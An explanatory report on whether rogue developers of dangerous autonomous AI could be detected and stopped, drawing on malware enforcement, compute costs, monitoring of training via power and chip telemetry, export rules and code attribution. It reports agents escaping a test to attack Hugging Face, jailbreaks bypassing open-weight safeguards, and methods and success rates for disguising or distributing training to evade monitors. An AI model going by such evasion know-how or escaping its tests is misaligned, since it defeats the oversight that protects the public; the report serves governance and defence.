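# Could a rogue developer of dangerous autonomous AI be detected and stopped?

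## Who would a rogue AI developer be, and why compare one with a malware author?

A rogue AI developer is a person or group that knowingly builds, alters or releases a dangerous autonomous AI and does not cooperate with the authorities. An autonomous AI pursues a goal over many steps, using computers and online services, without a person directing each step. Its core is a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a developer produces by training on huge amounts of data. Ordinary software around the model gives it a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser. Police and courts have little experience with people who deliberately misuse such systems, but they have dealt with people who write and run malicious software for more than two decades. That record is the closest thing to a test of whether enforcement could work.

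Unlike a careless company, a rogue developer acts knowingly. A company whose agents escape a test and attack someone else's website, as OpenAI's did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, may do as much damage as a criminal. But nobody has to search for the company, because it has offices, bank accounts, directors and lawyers who respond to inquiries.

Headlines more often apply "rogue" to the AI itself. Glyn Moody objects to that usage in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calling it an anthropomorphism that suits clickbait and hides the real issues. Distinguishing a rogue AI from a rogue developer also matters in practice. When an AI acts against its maker's wishes, the maker normally wants it stopped and can help, but a rogue developer may intend exactly what the system is doing and will resist efforts to stop it.

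A company that openly publishes a risky product is harder to classify. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China), is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They were writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so their framing calls for some caution. Z.ai released the model under its own name and is not a rogue developer as long as it answers to the authorities, but a rogue developer can still download the model and use it.

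### Three cases

What a rogue developer needs depends on where the work starts.

**Case A** is a group that trains a powerful model from scratch. Its main expense is compute, the chips and processing time needed to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) calculates the cost at March 2024 prices. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. At 40% efficiency, that is 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $7 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 costs ten times as much. Adding the paper's recommended 50% for bugs and breakdowns brings the totals to roughly $10 million and $104 million. With that allowance, finishing in a hundred days would take about 2,200 chips for the smaller run and 22,000 for the larger.

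Actual models fall in or near this range. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, and an estimated cost of $5.6 million. At the top end, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations each, and often far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These figures cover only the chip time for one training run, not salaries, data or abandoned experiments. A newcomer would also get a worse model than Anthropic does from the same number of operations. Case A therefore needs a team of specialists, months of preparation and a backer with at least tens of millions of dollars. Few besides a state, a rich company or a breakaway group from an existing laboratory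 could manage it.

**Case B** is someone who alters a downloaded open-weight model, for instance by removing its safeguards or training it further for a harmful purpose. The original developer has already paid for the initial training, which is the expensive part. The alteration is usually a short extra round of training on far less data, so it needs a small fraction of the original compute, and one skilled person or a small group could probably do it in days or weeks. The largest open-weight models, at around a trillion parameters, need a server full of specialised chips, which people can rent. Smaller ones run on a good home computer. As of August 2025, models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress.

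Some models hardly need altering. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

**Case C** is someone who runs an existing model as an autonomous agent for harmful ends. This person trains no model but still counts as a developer because they build the system around it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, argues that the unit of risk is increasingly the model together with its tools and its freedom to act. One person with a rented server or a paid account can start within hours or days.

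The running costs are small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had several models attempt an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for attempts, whether or not they succeeded; GLM-5.2 stalled partway, and the network had no active defenders. Successful attacks cost more, but still not much. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

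Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has also dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, so cost will keep few people out of cases B and C.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer in Case B can only use models that are available to download. The best models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and sell access. The time open-weight models take to catch up is roughly how much warning the authorities get after a dangerous ability first appears in public and before anyone can alter a model that has it.

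Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the general gap between open-weight and closed models at about three months. He took the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score of 337 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but the gap then grew by a day each day because the count runs to the current date.

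The gap looks longer for hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was about level with closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also dates from October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro could be downloaded.

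AISI's own testing suggests a slightly shorter lag. In July it estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model matched a closed model released about five months earlier, in June, on three new simulated networks.

Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found that they trailed closed models by four to six months on tests with public data and by eight to ten months on tests with private data, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see. All these measures start from the public release of a closed model, but laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. 机器之心 counted three unreleased Anthropic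 models, from August, September and November 2026. The companies therefore have more warning before open models catch up than the public figures suggest.

For planning, roughly three to seven months seems a fair estimate. Claude Mythos Preview fits it. Anthropic restricted access to that model in April 2026 because it could build sophisticated attacks unaided. In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such abilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users, and by September Fasano and colleagues judged that a downloadable model had strong abilities of the same kind. A few months is enough time to repair a good deal of software, but very little time to pass a law or negotiate an extradition treaty.

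### Malware and the people behind it

Malware is software that harms, spies on or takes over other people's computers. Some malware spreads by itself, and some depends on a victim opening a file. Once it has infected many computers, an operator may control them remotely as a network called a botnet, usually without the owners noticing. In the simplest design, the operator sends orders through a central command server, so seizing that server cuts the operator off. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize.

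Criminals make money from these tools in several ways. A booter is a website that sells attacks that flood a target with traffic until it fails, and its customers need no technical skill. A ransomware group locks or steals a victim's data and demands payment, usually in cryptocurrency.

Such crime has usually been divided among specialists. The Global Initiative, a civil-society organisation that studies organised crime, describes brokers who break into networks and sell the access, developers who write the malware, and others who extract the data. This division helps the police, because every partner is a possible informant and every deal may leave a record. AI could reduce the number of partners a criminal needs. According to the Global Initiative, FunkSec, a group with apparently limited skill whose code came largely from AI, briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware actor in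 2024. A single person in case C might have no accomplices who could inform the police.

### Five steps and two targets

To stop either kind of offender, the authorities have to get through a chain of tasks:

1. Notice the activity, before or after it does harm.
2. Identify the person behind it. Investigators call this attribution: establishing which machine, account, person or state is behind an act.
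3. Reach that person in law, with an offence that fits and a country willing to arrest or hand over the suspect.
4. Halt the system.
5. Keep it halted, against attempts by the same person or by others to restart it.

The person who runs malware and the system itself are separate targets, so authorities can act against them in either order. Police can disable a botnet without knowing who runs it, and prosecutors can charge someone they may never arrest. Arresting the operator does not remove the malware from infected computers, and seizing a command server leaves the operator free to build another network with the same skills and perhaps the same code.

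Whether acting against the developer also stops the model depends on the case. In case A, before any release, the people and the only copies of the model may sit in one organisation, so a single raid could secure both. Once the weights are public, punishing the developer does not remove the copies. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible, since people can copy the model and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. In case B the weights are public from the start, so the original model stays available whatever happens to the person who altered it. In case C, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access can cut the agent off at once by closing the account, but it cannot do this to an agent that runs on a downloaded copy.

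### What carries over from malware, and what does not

Rogue AI developers and malware authors are similar mostly in form. Malware and model weights are both files that cost almost nothing to copy. The people who make them can work under false names, through stolen accounts and rented machines, and the developer, the servers and the victims may all be in different countries. The harm can also spread beyond the developer's control. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread by itself to more than 100 countries and caused at least $10 billion in damage, according to the Global Initiative. Whether the attackers lost control of it or accepted the spread is still disputed.

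Of the differences between the two, the need for compute helps the authorities most. A malware author needs only a laptop, while someone training a leading model needs specialised hardware worth millions of dollars. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that regulators can estimate how much compute a model will need before training and verify the amount afterwards. Regulators can therefore watch the hardware, if they have a method for doing so. This advantage is large in case A, small in case B and almost nonexistent in case C, where one person runs a single agent.

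Some rogue AI developers may be harder to trace than malware authors because of their motives. Most of the criminals in the malware record wanted money, so they advertised, took payments and quarrelled with partners, which left traces that investigators could follow. Many people in case C will probably want money too, but a developer who acts from conviction, for a state or out of curiosity needs no customers and leaves fewer of these traces.

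An autonomous AI also differs from most malware in what it can do once its developer is gone. Many botnets sit idle when their orders stop. NotPetya needed no further orders, but it could only repeat what its developers had programmed. An autonomous AI can try another route when the first one fails, and in the Hugging Face attack a group of agents broke into an outside company's network with nobody directing them. Arresting the developer of such a system might not end the attack.

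## Would anyone notice the work before the AI is released?

A malware author needs only a laptop, so victims and security companies usually don't learn of the malware until it spreads. The hardware for training a powerful AI model is harder to hide. Somebody has to sell or rent out the chips, house them, power them and keep them running. Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities, banks and employees each see part of this work, and satellites may photograph the building.

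Most of these observers have no reason to suspect a crime, because many companies train models legally. The authorities will hear of a rogue developer only if somebody who holds a relevant record understands what it shows and passes it on. Researchers have worked mainly on the technical problem of recognising training from outside.

### What a large site shows from outside

Chips that run for months use a great deal of power and turn it into heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the signs of a big data centre in satellite photographs: very large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with wide fans. In two test cases, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the photographs did not always match what the companies had announced. Epoch AI combines such photographs with building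 permits and other local records. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's staff count the cooling fans to estimate a site's power use, though the true cooling capacity can be twice or half their estimate.

In November 2025 Epoch AI's public map still covered only about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Governments with their own satellites presumably see more, but satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building or who is using them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that the images are of limited use for this reason. The Federation of American Scientists agrees about the chips but maintains that the images can verify construction and support rough estimates of capacity.

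A rogue developer's site might also be too small to stand out. The satellite study deals with data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and smaller ones may occupy existing, ordinary-looking buildings. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that one Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At that rate, the 2,200 chips that could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a hundred days would need about 3.6 megawatts, and the 22,000 chips for a run of 10^26 would need about 36. Parshall treats sites above roughly 10 megawatts as easy to find by satellite, so the larger run would probably be visible to someone who was looking. The smaller run would need perhaps 600 square metres of floor, which many warehouses could provide.

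### Telling training from other work

Even if the authorities know about a data centre, they still have to work out whether its chips are training a model or running a finished one to answer requests (inference).

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose detecting training with a meter on the site's electricity supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange, creating a regular pattern. Inference doesn't produce this pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

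The beat drifts, for instance when one overheated chip slows down all the others, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues follow it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. They then look for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

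V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j) − Σ |k(j) − k(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, and L(j) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the chosen frequency stands out in frame j. The last term counts the steps of one sixteenth of a hertz that the path moves from one frame to the next. A real beat scores well because it stays strong and moves slowly, while a path that jumps between random peaks loses a point for every step.

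The method caught at least 96% of training windows when the operator was not hiding anything, with the alarm threshold set so that 1% of windows without the main training run triggered it. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day if each window were judged alone. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built a test that accumulates evidence over many windows, designed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site. It wrongly flagged three of 2,000 simulated honest sites in a day.

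They then tried eight ways for an operator to disguise the beat. Only extreme versions of one of them worked well. The most effective version hid training in 73% of windows, but the day-long test caught 87% of the runs that used it. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the test continued. In a small experiment, this disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same model quality by 93%.

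These are good results, but every power reading came from a computer model of a data centre. Published measurements support the training part of that model. The researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Other loads with a similar rhythm, including some kinds of inference, could also set off the alarm. A modest meter that takes two readings a second is enough, but smart meters in American businesses typically record every 15 minutes or every hour. An inspector would have to know about the site, get permission to fit a meter and make sure nobody tampered with it.

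Readings from inside the chips can indicate more directly whether they are being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. None of these reveals the model or its data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of non-training work for training.

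They also spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The classifier learned to recognise every disguise it was trained on. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and the detection rate for disguises from that round fell to between 43% and 87% when the classifier had not been trained on them. The lowest figure was for a light form of fine-tuning, the short extra training someone might use to alter a downloaded model.

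This evidence is stronger than the power simulations because it comes from real hardware. But the method depends on genuine readings. A cloud company can take readings from the machines it rents out, while a developer who owns the machines could send false ones unless the chips had tamper-resistant reporting built in. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

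### Spreading the training across many places

A developer might avoid using a single large site. In distributed training, many small sites each train a copy of the model and occasionally exchange compressed updates over the internet. If this works on a large scale, there may be no conspicuous building or single power supply to watch.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer splitting training across sites that each had no more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That is the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty linked to Rahman's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and no stricter limit has appeared in the literature. A run of 10^25 operations would need 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, about three times the cost of doing it at one site. A run of 10^26 would need 4,706 sites and $3.8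 billion of hardware. Because this way of training is inefficient, the larger run would produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient run of 2 × 10^25.

The upper figures are uncertain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than 10^26. Parshall reran the simulation with some corrections and faster connections, and found that 10^26 operations would take 298 sites instead of 4,706. At Rahman's price of $25,000 a chip, the chips for the 298 sites would cost about $120 million. The cost of spreading out might therefore stop a private group, or a rich one might be able to afford it.

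Rahman and Parshall also disagree about whether outsiders could detect sites below the monitoring threshold. Rahman writes that neither heat nor electricity use would reveal them. Parshall argues that electricity use would reveal many of them. Sixteen H100 chips with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use that much on average, but most businesses use far less at night than during the day. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had demand nearly as steady as a training site's.

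Utilities have already found loads of this size. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, in Canada, compared the electricity leaving its substations with customers' meter readings to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power. At the peak there were perhaps 4,000 such sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the company cut the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, which led to a lawsuit. So police can sometimes get customers' electricity data without a treaty. But BC Hydro was losing money, and a utility has much less reason to investigate a developer who pays the electricity bill.

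Sites that share a meter with a larger business are harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask 16 chips. Electricity records would not settle the matter for these, so somebody would have to visit. If inspectors visit a random share p of the possible sites and the developer is using k of them, the chance that they miss every one is:

(1 − p)^k

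If a run of 10^26 operations were spread over 298 sites, inspectors would have to visit about 1% of the possible hosts to cut the chance of missing every site to 5%. Over two years, that is about 1,200 visits a year. A run of 10^25 operations would use only 15 sites, so inspectors would have to visit 18% of the hosts, or about 21,000 a year. Under assumptions less favourable to the inspectors, the smaller run would require 37,000 to 40,000 visits a year. Random searches are therefore much less effective against the smaller project, though these numbers are imaginable, since the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

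All of this assumes that a treaty lets inspectors enter businesses they don't suspect of anything, and that they find whatever is there on every visit. In Parshall's scenario, the treaty also slows AI progress, so a two-year training run would be worth finishing. Parshall discloses that AI wrote the paper's appendices, which contain many of the technical details.

### People and payments

Rahman concludes that a register of chips, rewards for informants, surprise inspections and financial investigation could together make distributed training projects detectable again. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve almost nothing, in Rahman's assessment, because the traffic is encrypted and its volume is unremarkable. Spreading a project across more sites makes it harder to see from above but exposes it to more people, because every additional site needs equipment, installation, an internet connection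 and occasional repairs.

Parshall estimates that a site with 16 chips needs hands-on work by a technician about once a year. A project with 130 sites would therefore keep one or two people busy with repairs alone, and electricians, building managers and the host businesses might notice an odd installation. A single data centre could be run by a small and perhaps loyal team.

Informants are a promising source for this reason, and a programme to reward them would need no new hardware. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of any penalty that results from their tip. By 2026 the US Senate had passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of smuggled AI chips, though it would not cover unauthorised training. Rahman rates informant programmes as highly effective against private developers and weak against governments,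 since an American programme can hardly reach or protect an employee of a secret state project abroad. These ratings are judgements that nobody has tested on an AI project. They also depend on workers knowing what they are helping to build, and an electrician who wires a room full of servers would probably see nothing unusual about it.

Payments also leave records. According to Rahman, hardware for a distributed model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost about $441 million, and investigators could easily detect private purchases of that size. They could look for buyers who split a large order into small ones, just as banks already look for customers who split up cash deposits. This argument is persuasive for hundreds of millions of dollars, but less so for the $31 million of the smaller run, when companies all over the world are buying AI hardware.

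### Who buys the chips, and who rents them

A register that tracked every advanced chip from owner to owner would help in nearly all of these situations. None exists, and one started now would have trouble covering the chips already in use. The nearest thing is the record of buyers created by US export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences and decides who abroad may buy advanced American chips.

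Its rules have also begun to require information about people who use chips remotely. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of Nvidia's H200 chips for China. The exporter had to describe how the buyer would check its customers' identities, and had to list remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS guidance from May confirmed that a sale to a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever the company is located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

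Chinese companies could still get round the restrictions by renting chips in a third country instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent this (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, which is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips. Linked data centres count together. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence.

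The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their large customers are and who owns those customers, which could help an investigator later. But it has gaps as a way of noticing rogue developers. It applies according to where a company has its headquarters, regardless of what the company is doing, so it doesn't cover a dangerous project run by Americans or Europeans. It also leaves out anyone below the threshold, even though a run of 10^25 operations would take only a little over nine months with 758 H100 chips.

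Identity checks by cloud companies, which banks call "know your customer" checks, could reach more people. Seferis and Fist point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026) that cloud companies already hold much of what they would need, including names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. A US executive order of October 2023 imposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks billing records can be used for monitoring today and formal identity checks will be feasible soon. The main weakness is that each company sees only its own customers, so someone turned away by one provider can go to another or divide the work among several.

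Seferis and Fist think the authorities could probably detect work divided into smaller jobs. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that each records how much compute every customer uses, and that the companies report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The reports could use code numbers instead of names and would still show when several modest jobs belonged to the same customer or project. Only part of this reporting exists, however, and it would have to work across the United States, Europe and China to cover the market. It also would not cover chips that a developer owns, and a developer using a false identity could pass the identity checks.

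### Large projects, altered models and single agents

In case A, where a group trains a powerful model from scratch, somebody would probably notice a project using about 10^26 operations in one place, because it would use as much electricity as a small town. At 10^25 operations, detection looks much less certain. At either scale, ordinary police would depend on a tip from an employee, supplier, cloud company or intelligence service, because they have neither treaty inspectors nor permission to put meters on data centres. They would then have to establish that the model was dangerous, which none of these traces can show. If a government is behind the project, other countries may detect it, but its own police are unlikely to intervene.

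The work is unlikely to be noticed in case B, where someone alters a downloaded model. A single server with eight H100 chips draws about 13 kilowatts with cooling, and the work may take only days. The draft treaty that sets the limit at 16 chips would also ban fine-tuning above 10^23 operations, but eight H100 chips running at 40% efficiency would take about six months to perform that many. Most alterations would therefore fall below the strictest limits in the literature, even if countries adopted them. To a cloud company renting out the server, the work would look like any other customer's training. Someone who altered a smaller model on a home computer might leave no distinctive trace unless they told someone.

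There may be no training to detect in case C, where someone runs an existing model as an agent. If the person uses a paid account, the company that sells access handles every request and may recognise an attack while the person is still preparing it. If the person runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no company sees the requests, and the machine looks like any other busy computer to a utility or a landlord. The first sign will then probably be the harm itself, as it usually is with malware, and investigators will have to trace it back to a person.

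## How do investigators find out who made or runs malicious software?

When harm is the first sign of a rogue developer, investigators start with a damaged computer and whatever the attacker left on it. They may then have to work out which machine sent the attack, which online persona controlled that machine, who is behind the persona, and whether a state sponsored that person. Each question needs different evidence, and investigators may answer one but not the next.

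### Machine, persona, person and state

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Network records point to a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has taken control of it from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's leader is friends with a Russian intelligence officer, who complained to him over dinner two weeks earlier about activity at the San Francisco site. Neither of them mentioned hacking. Investigators could identify every computer in this chain and still not know whether Russia was responsible.

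The first step is to trace the attacker's IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, and even this can fail. The attacked computer may have recorded an address. Investigators can find out which internet company holds it and subpoena the subscriber's name. But the company may have already deleted the record, or many customers may share the address. If investigators do get a name, it belongs to whoever pays for the connection, who may not be the attacker.

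Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from technical questions to political ones. Intruders leave traces of how they got in, which a specialist can examine, but investigators have to infer motive and sponsorship, often with help from informants or intercepted calls. Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike followed one trail from the technical level to the political. The researcher began with the username "cpyy", which had appeared in a series of coordinated breaches. Registration data connected it to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album included pictures of military hats and of a building. The researcher located the building in Shanghai and recognised it as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

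Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agree, though they report that other security companies were more sceptical of research into personas. Each link could have been wrong on its own, since people register websites under false names and a soldier can commit crimes without orders. If investigators were 90% sure of each of three independent links, they would be only about 73% sure of the whole chain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

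How certain investigators need to be depends on what they want to do. To block a server, they only need to identify the machine. To charge someone, prosecutors need a named person and, as Keitner explains in *Attribution by Indictment*, enough admissible evidence to make a conviction probable. An intelligence report can call a conclusion "likely", but an indictment has to state it as fact. Gathering the extra evidence can take years. In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures, and many people doubted it until prosecutors charged a named programmer in September 2018.

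### Clues inside the program

Programmers reuse their work, so investigators compare new malware with old. Duqu, a spying program that researchers found in 2011, shared important parts with Stuxnet, which had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Outsiders could not easily have obtained that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both programs. Such a match links two programs but doesn't show who wrote them, and it is weak evidence when the shared code is on sale or free to download.

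Attackers' language and working hours can suggest their country. The spying program Careto contained Spanish slang, and its developers' computers had Spanish language settings. Five Chinese officers whom the United States charged in 2014 had set their malware to stop checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched office hours in Shanghai. Both kinds of clue are easy to fake, so investigators can use them only as supporting evidence.

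Some attackers plant clues to blame someone else. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a record of the programming tools used to build it, and this record matched earlier North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the record did not fit the rest of the program. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The Cipher Brief points out that planted clues can weaken public confidence in an accusation, and with it the political will to respond, even if they don't fool an intelligence service. A false trail is harder to maintain when investigators also have server logs, payment records and informants, because all of these would have to implicate the same wrong culprit.

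### Writing style in code

Programmers also have habits, such as how they name things and how deeply they nest one instruction inside another. Stylometry means measuring such habits to identify an author.

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues tested this in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), using entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which programmers solve set problems. They measured each file's layout, vocabulary and syntax tree, which is a diagram of how the instructions fit together. The syntax tree was the most useful of these. They trained a classifier of 300 decision trees on eight files per person, each about 70 lines long, and the trees then voted on who had written a new file.

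Police usually get malware in compiled form, as machine code without the original names and comments. Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, used software to reconstruct part of the original structure and found that much of the programmer's style remained. Accuracy also depends on the number of candidates. For ordinary prose, Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) cites a success rate of 20% among 100,000 possible authors, which is far better than guessing but still wrong in most cases.

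| Study | Material | Candidates | Correct author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Contest code | 250 | 98% |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Contest code | 1,600 | 94% |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled contest code | 100 | 96% |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled contest code | 600 | 83% |
| Caliskan and colleagues | Compiled programs from the code-sharing site GitHub | 50 | 65% |
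| Princeton CITP | Prose | 100,000 | 20% |

The GitHub result is probably the best guide to real investigations. With only 50 candidates, accuracy fell to 65%, partly because real programs contain borrowed code. Caliskan and colleagues also tried their method on four members of a hacker forum. It correctly matched the three who had left enough samples and found no match for the fourth. This is encouraging, but four people is a small sample, and the researchers did not test encrypted programs or programs written by teams.

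Most of these figures also assume that the real author is among the candidates. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) reviewed 47 studies and found that the field relies heavily on this assumption and on a few datasets. With malware, researchers are also often unsure who wrote their samples and may treat a whole group as one author.

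A classifier can be set to reject matches with low confidence. In a test with 30 candidates, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rejected any match that won less than 15% of the votes from the classifier's decision trees. This correctly excluded all 420 files by people who weren't among the candidates, though the file closest to the threshold got 14.7% of the votes.

Newer methods have not removed the basic limits. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven language models on code by 463 developers. Mistakes were concentrated in short samples and in problems that most people solve the same way. On one set of puzzle solutions, accuracy was 94% for C# but only 64% for C++. They attribute the gap to the more uniform style of the C++ solutions, but the C# solutions also had only four possible authors, while the C++ solutions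 had 142. Deliberate changes to the code misled an older method in 42% of attempts, though most of the language models were misled less often.

### Why a good match can still be the wrong person

Suppose police have a coding-style test that wrongly matches 1% of innocent programmers to a piece of malware. If they run it on 10,000 people, one of whom wrote the malware, it will flag about 100 innocent people. Even if the test never misses the real author, a flagged person has only about a 1 in 101 chance of being guilty.

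If all N candidates are equally likely at the start and the false-positive rate is f, the chance that a flagged person is the author is:

1 / (1 + f × (N − 1))

If other evidence has already narrowed the 10,000 suspects to five, a match on the same test has a 96% chance of being correct. A second, independent clue that also fits only 1% of innocent people would help in a similar way, by cutting the 100 false matches among the 10,000 to about one.

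Actual error rates can be much higher than 1%. In one experiment, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used a classifier to test whether a particular suspect had written a disputed file, and it wrongly attributed someone else's code to the suspect about 18% of the time. At that rate, a search of 10,000 programmers would flag about 1,800 innocent people. Investigators could demand a stronger match, but they would then miss the real author more often. Coding style can therefore help investigators compare a few suspects, but using it to find a suspect is dangerous.

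### When an AI writes the code

If an AI model writes most of a program, the style may be the model's and not the criminal's. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the model. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) treats this as a separate task from identifying a human author or detecting that a person had AI help. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy in telling 20 models apart, and *AgenTag* (2026) identifies coding agents by their behaviour.

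Knowing which AI model was used helps most when the model is closed, because investigators then know which company to ask for records. An open-weight model could have been running on anyone's computer.

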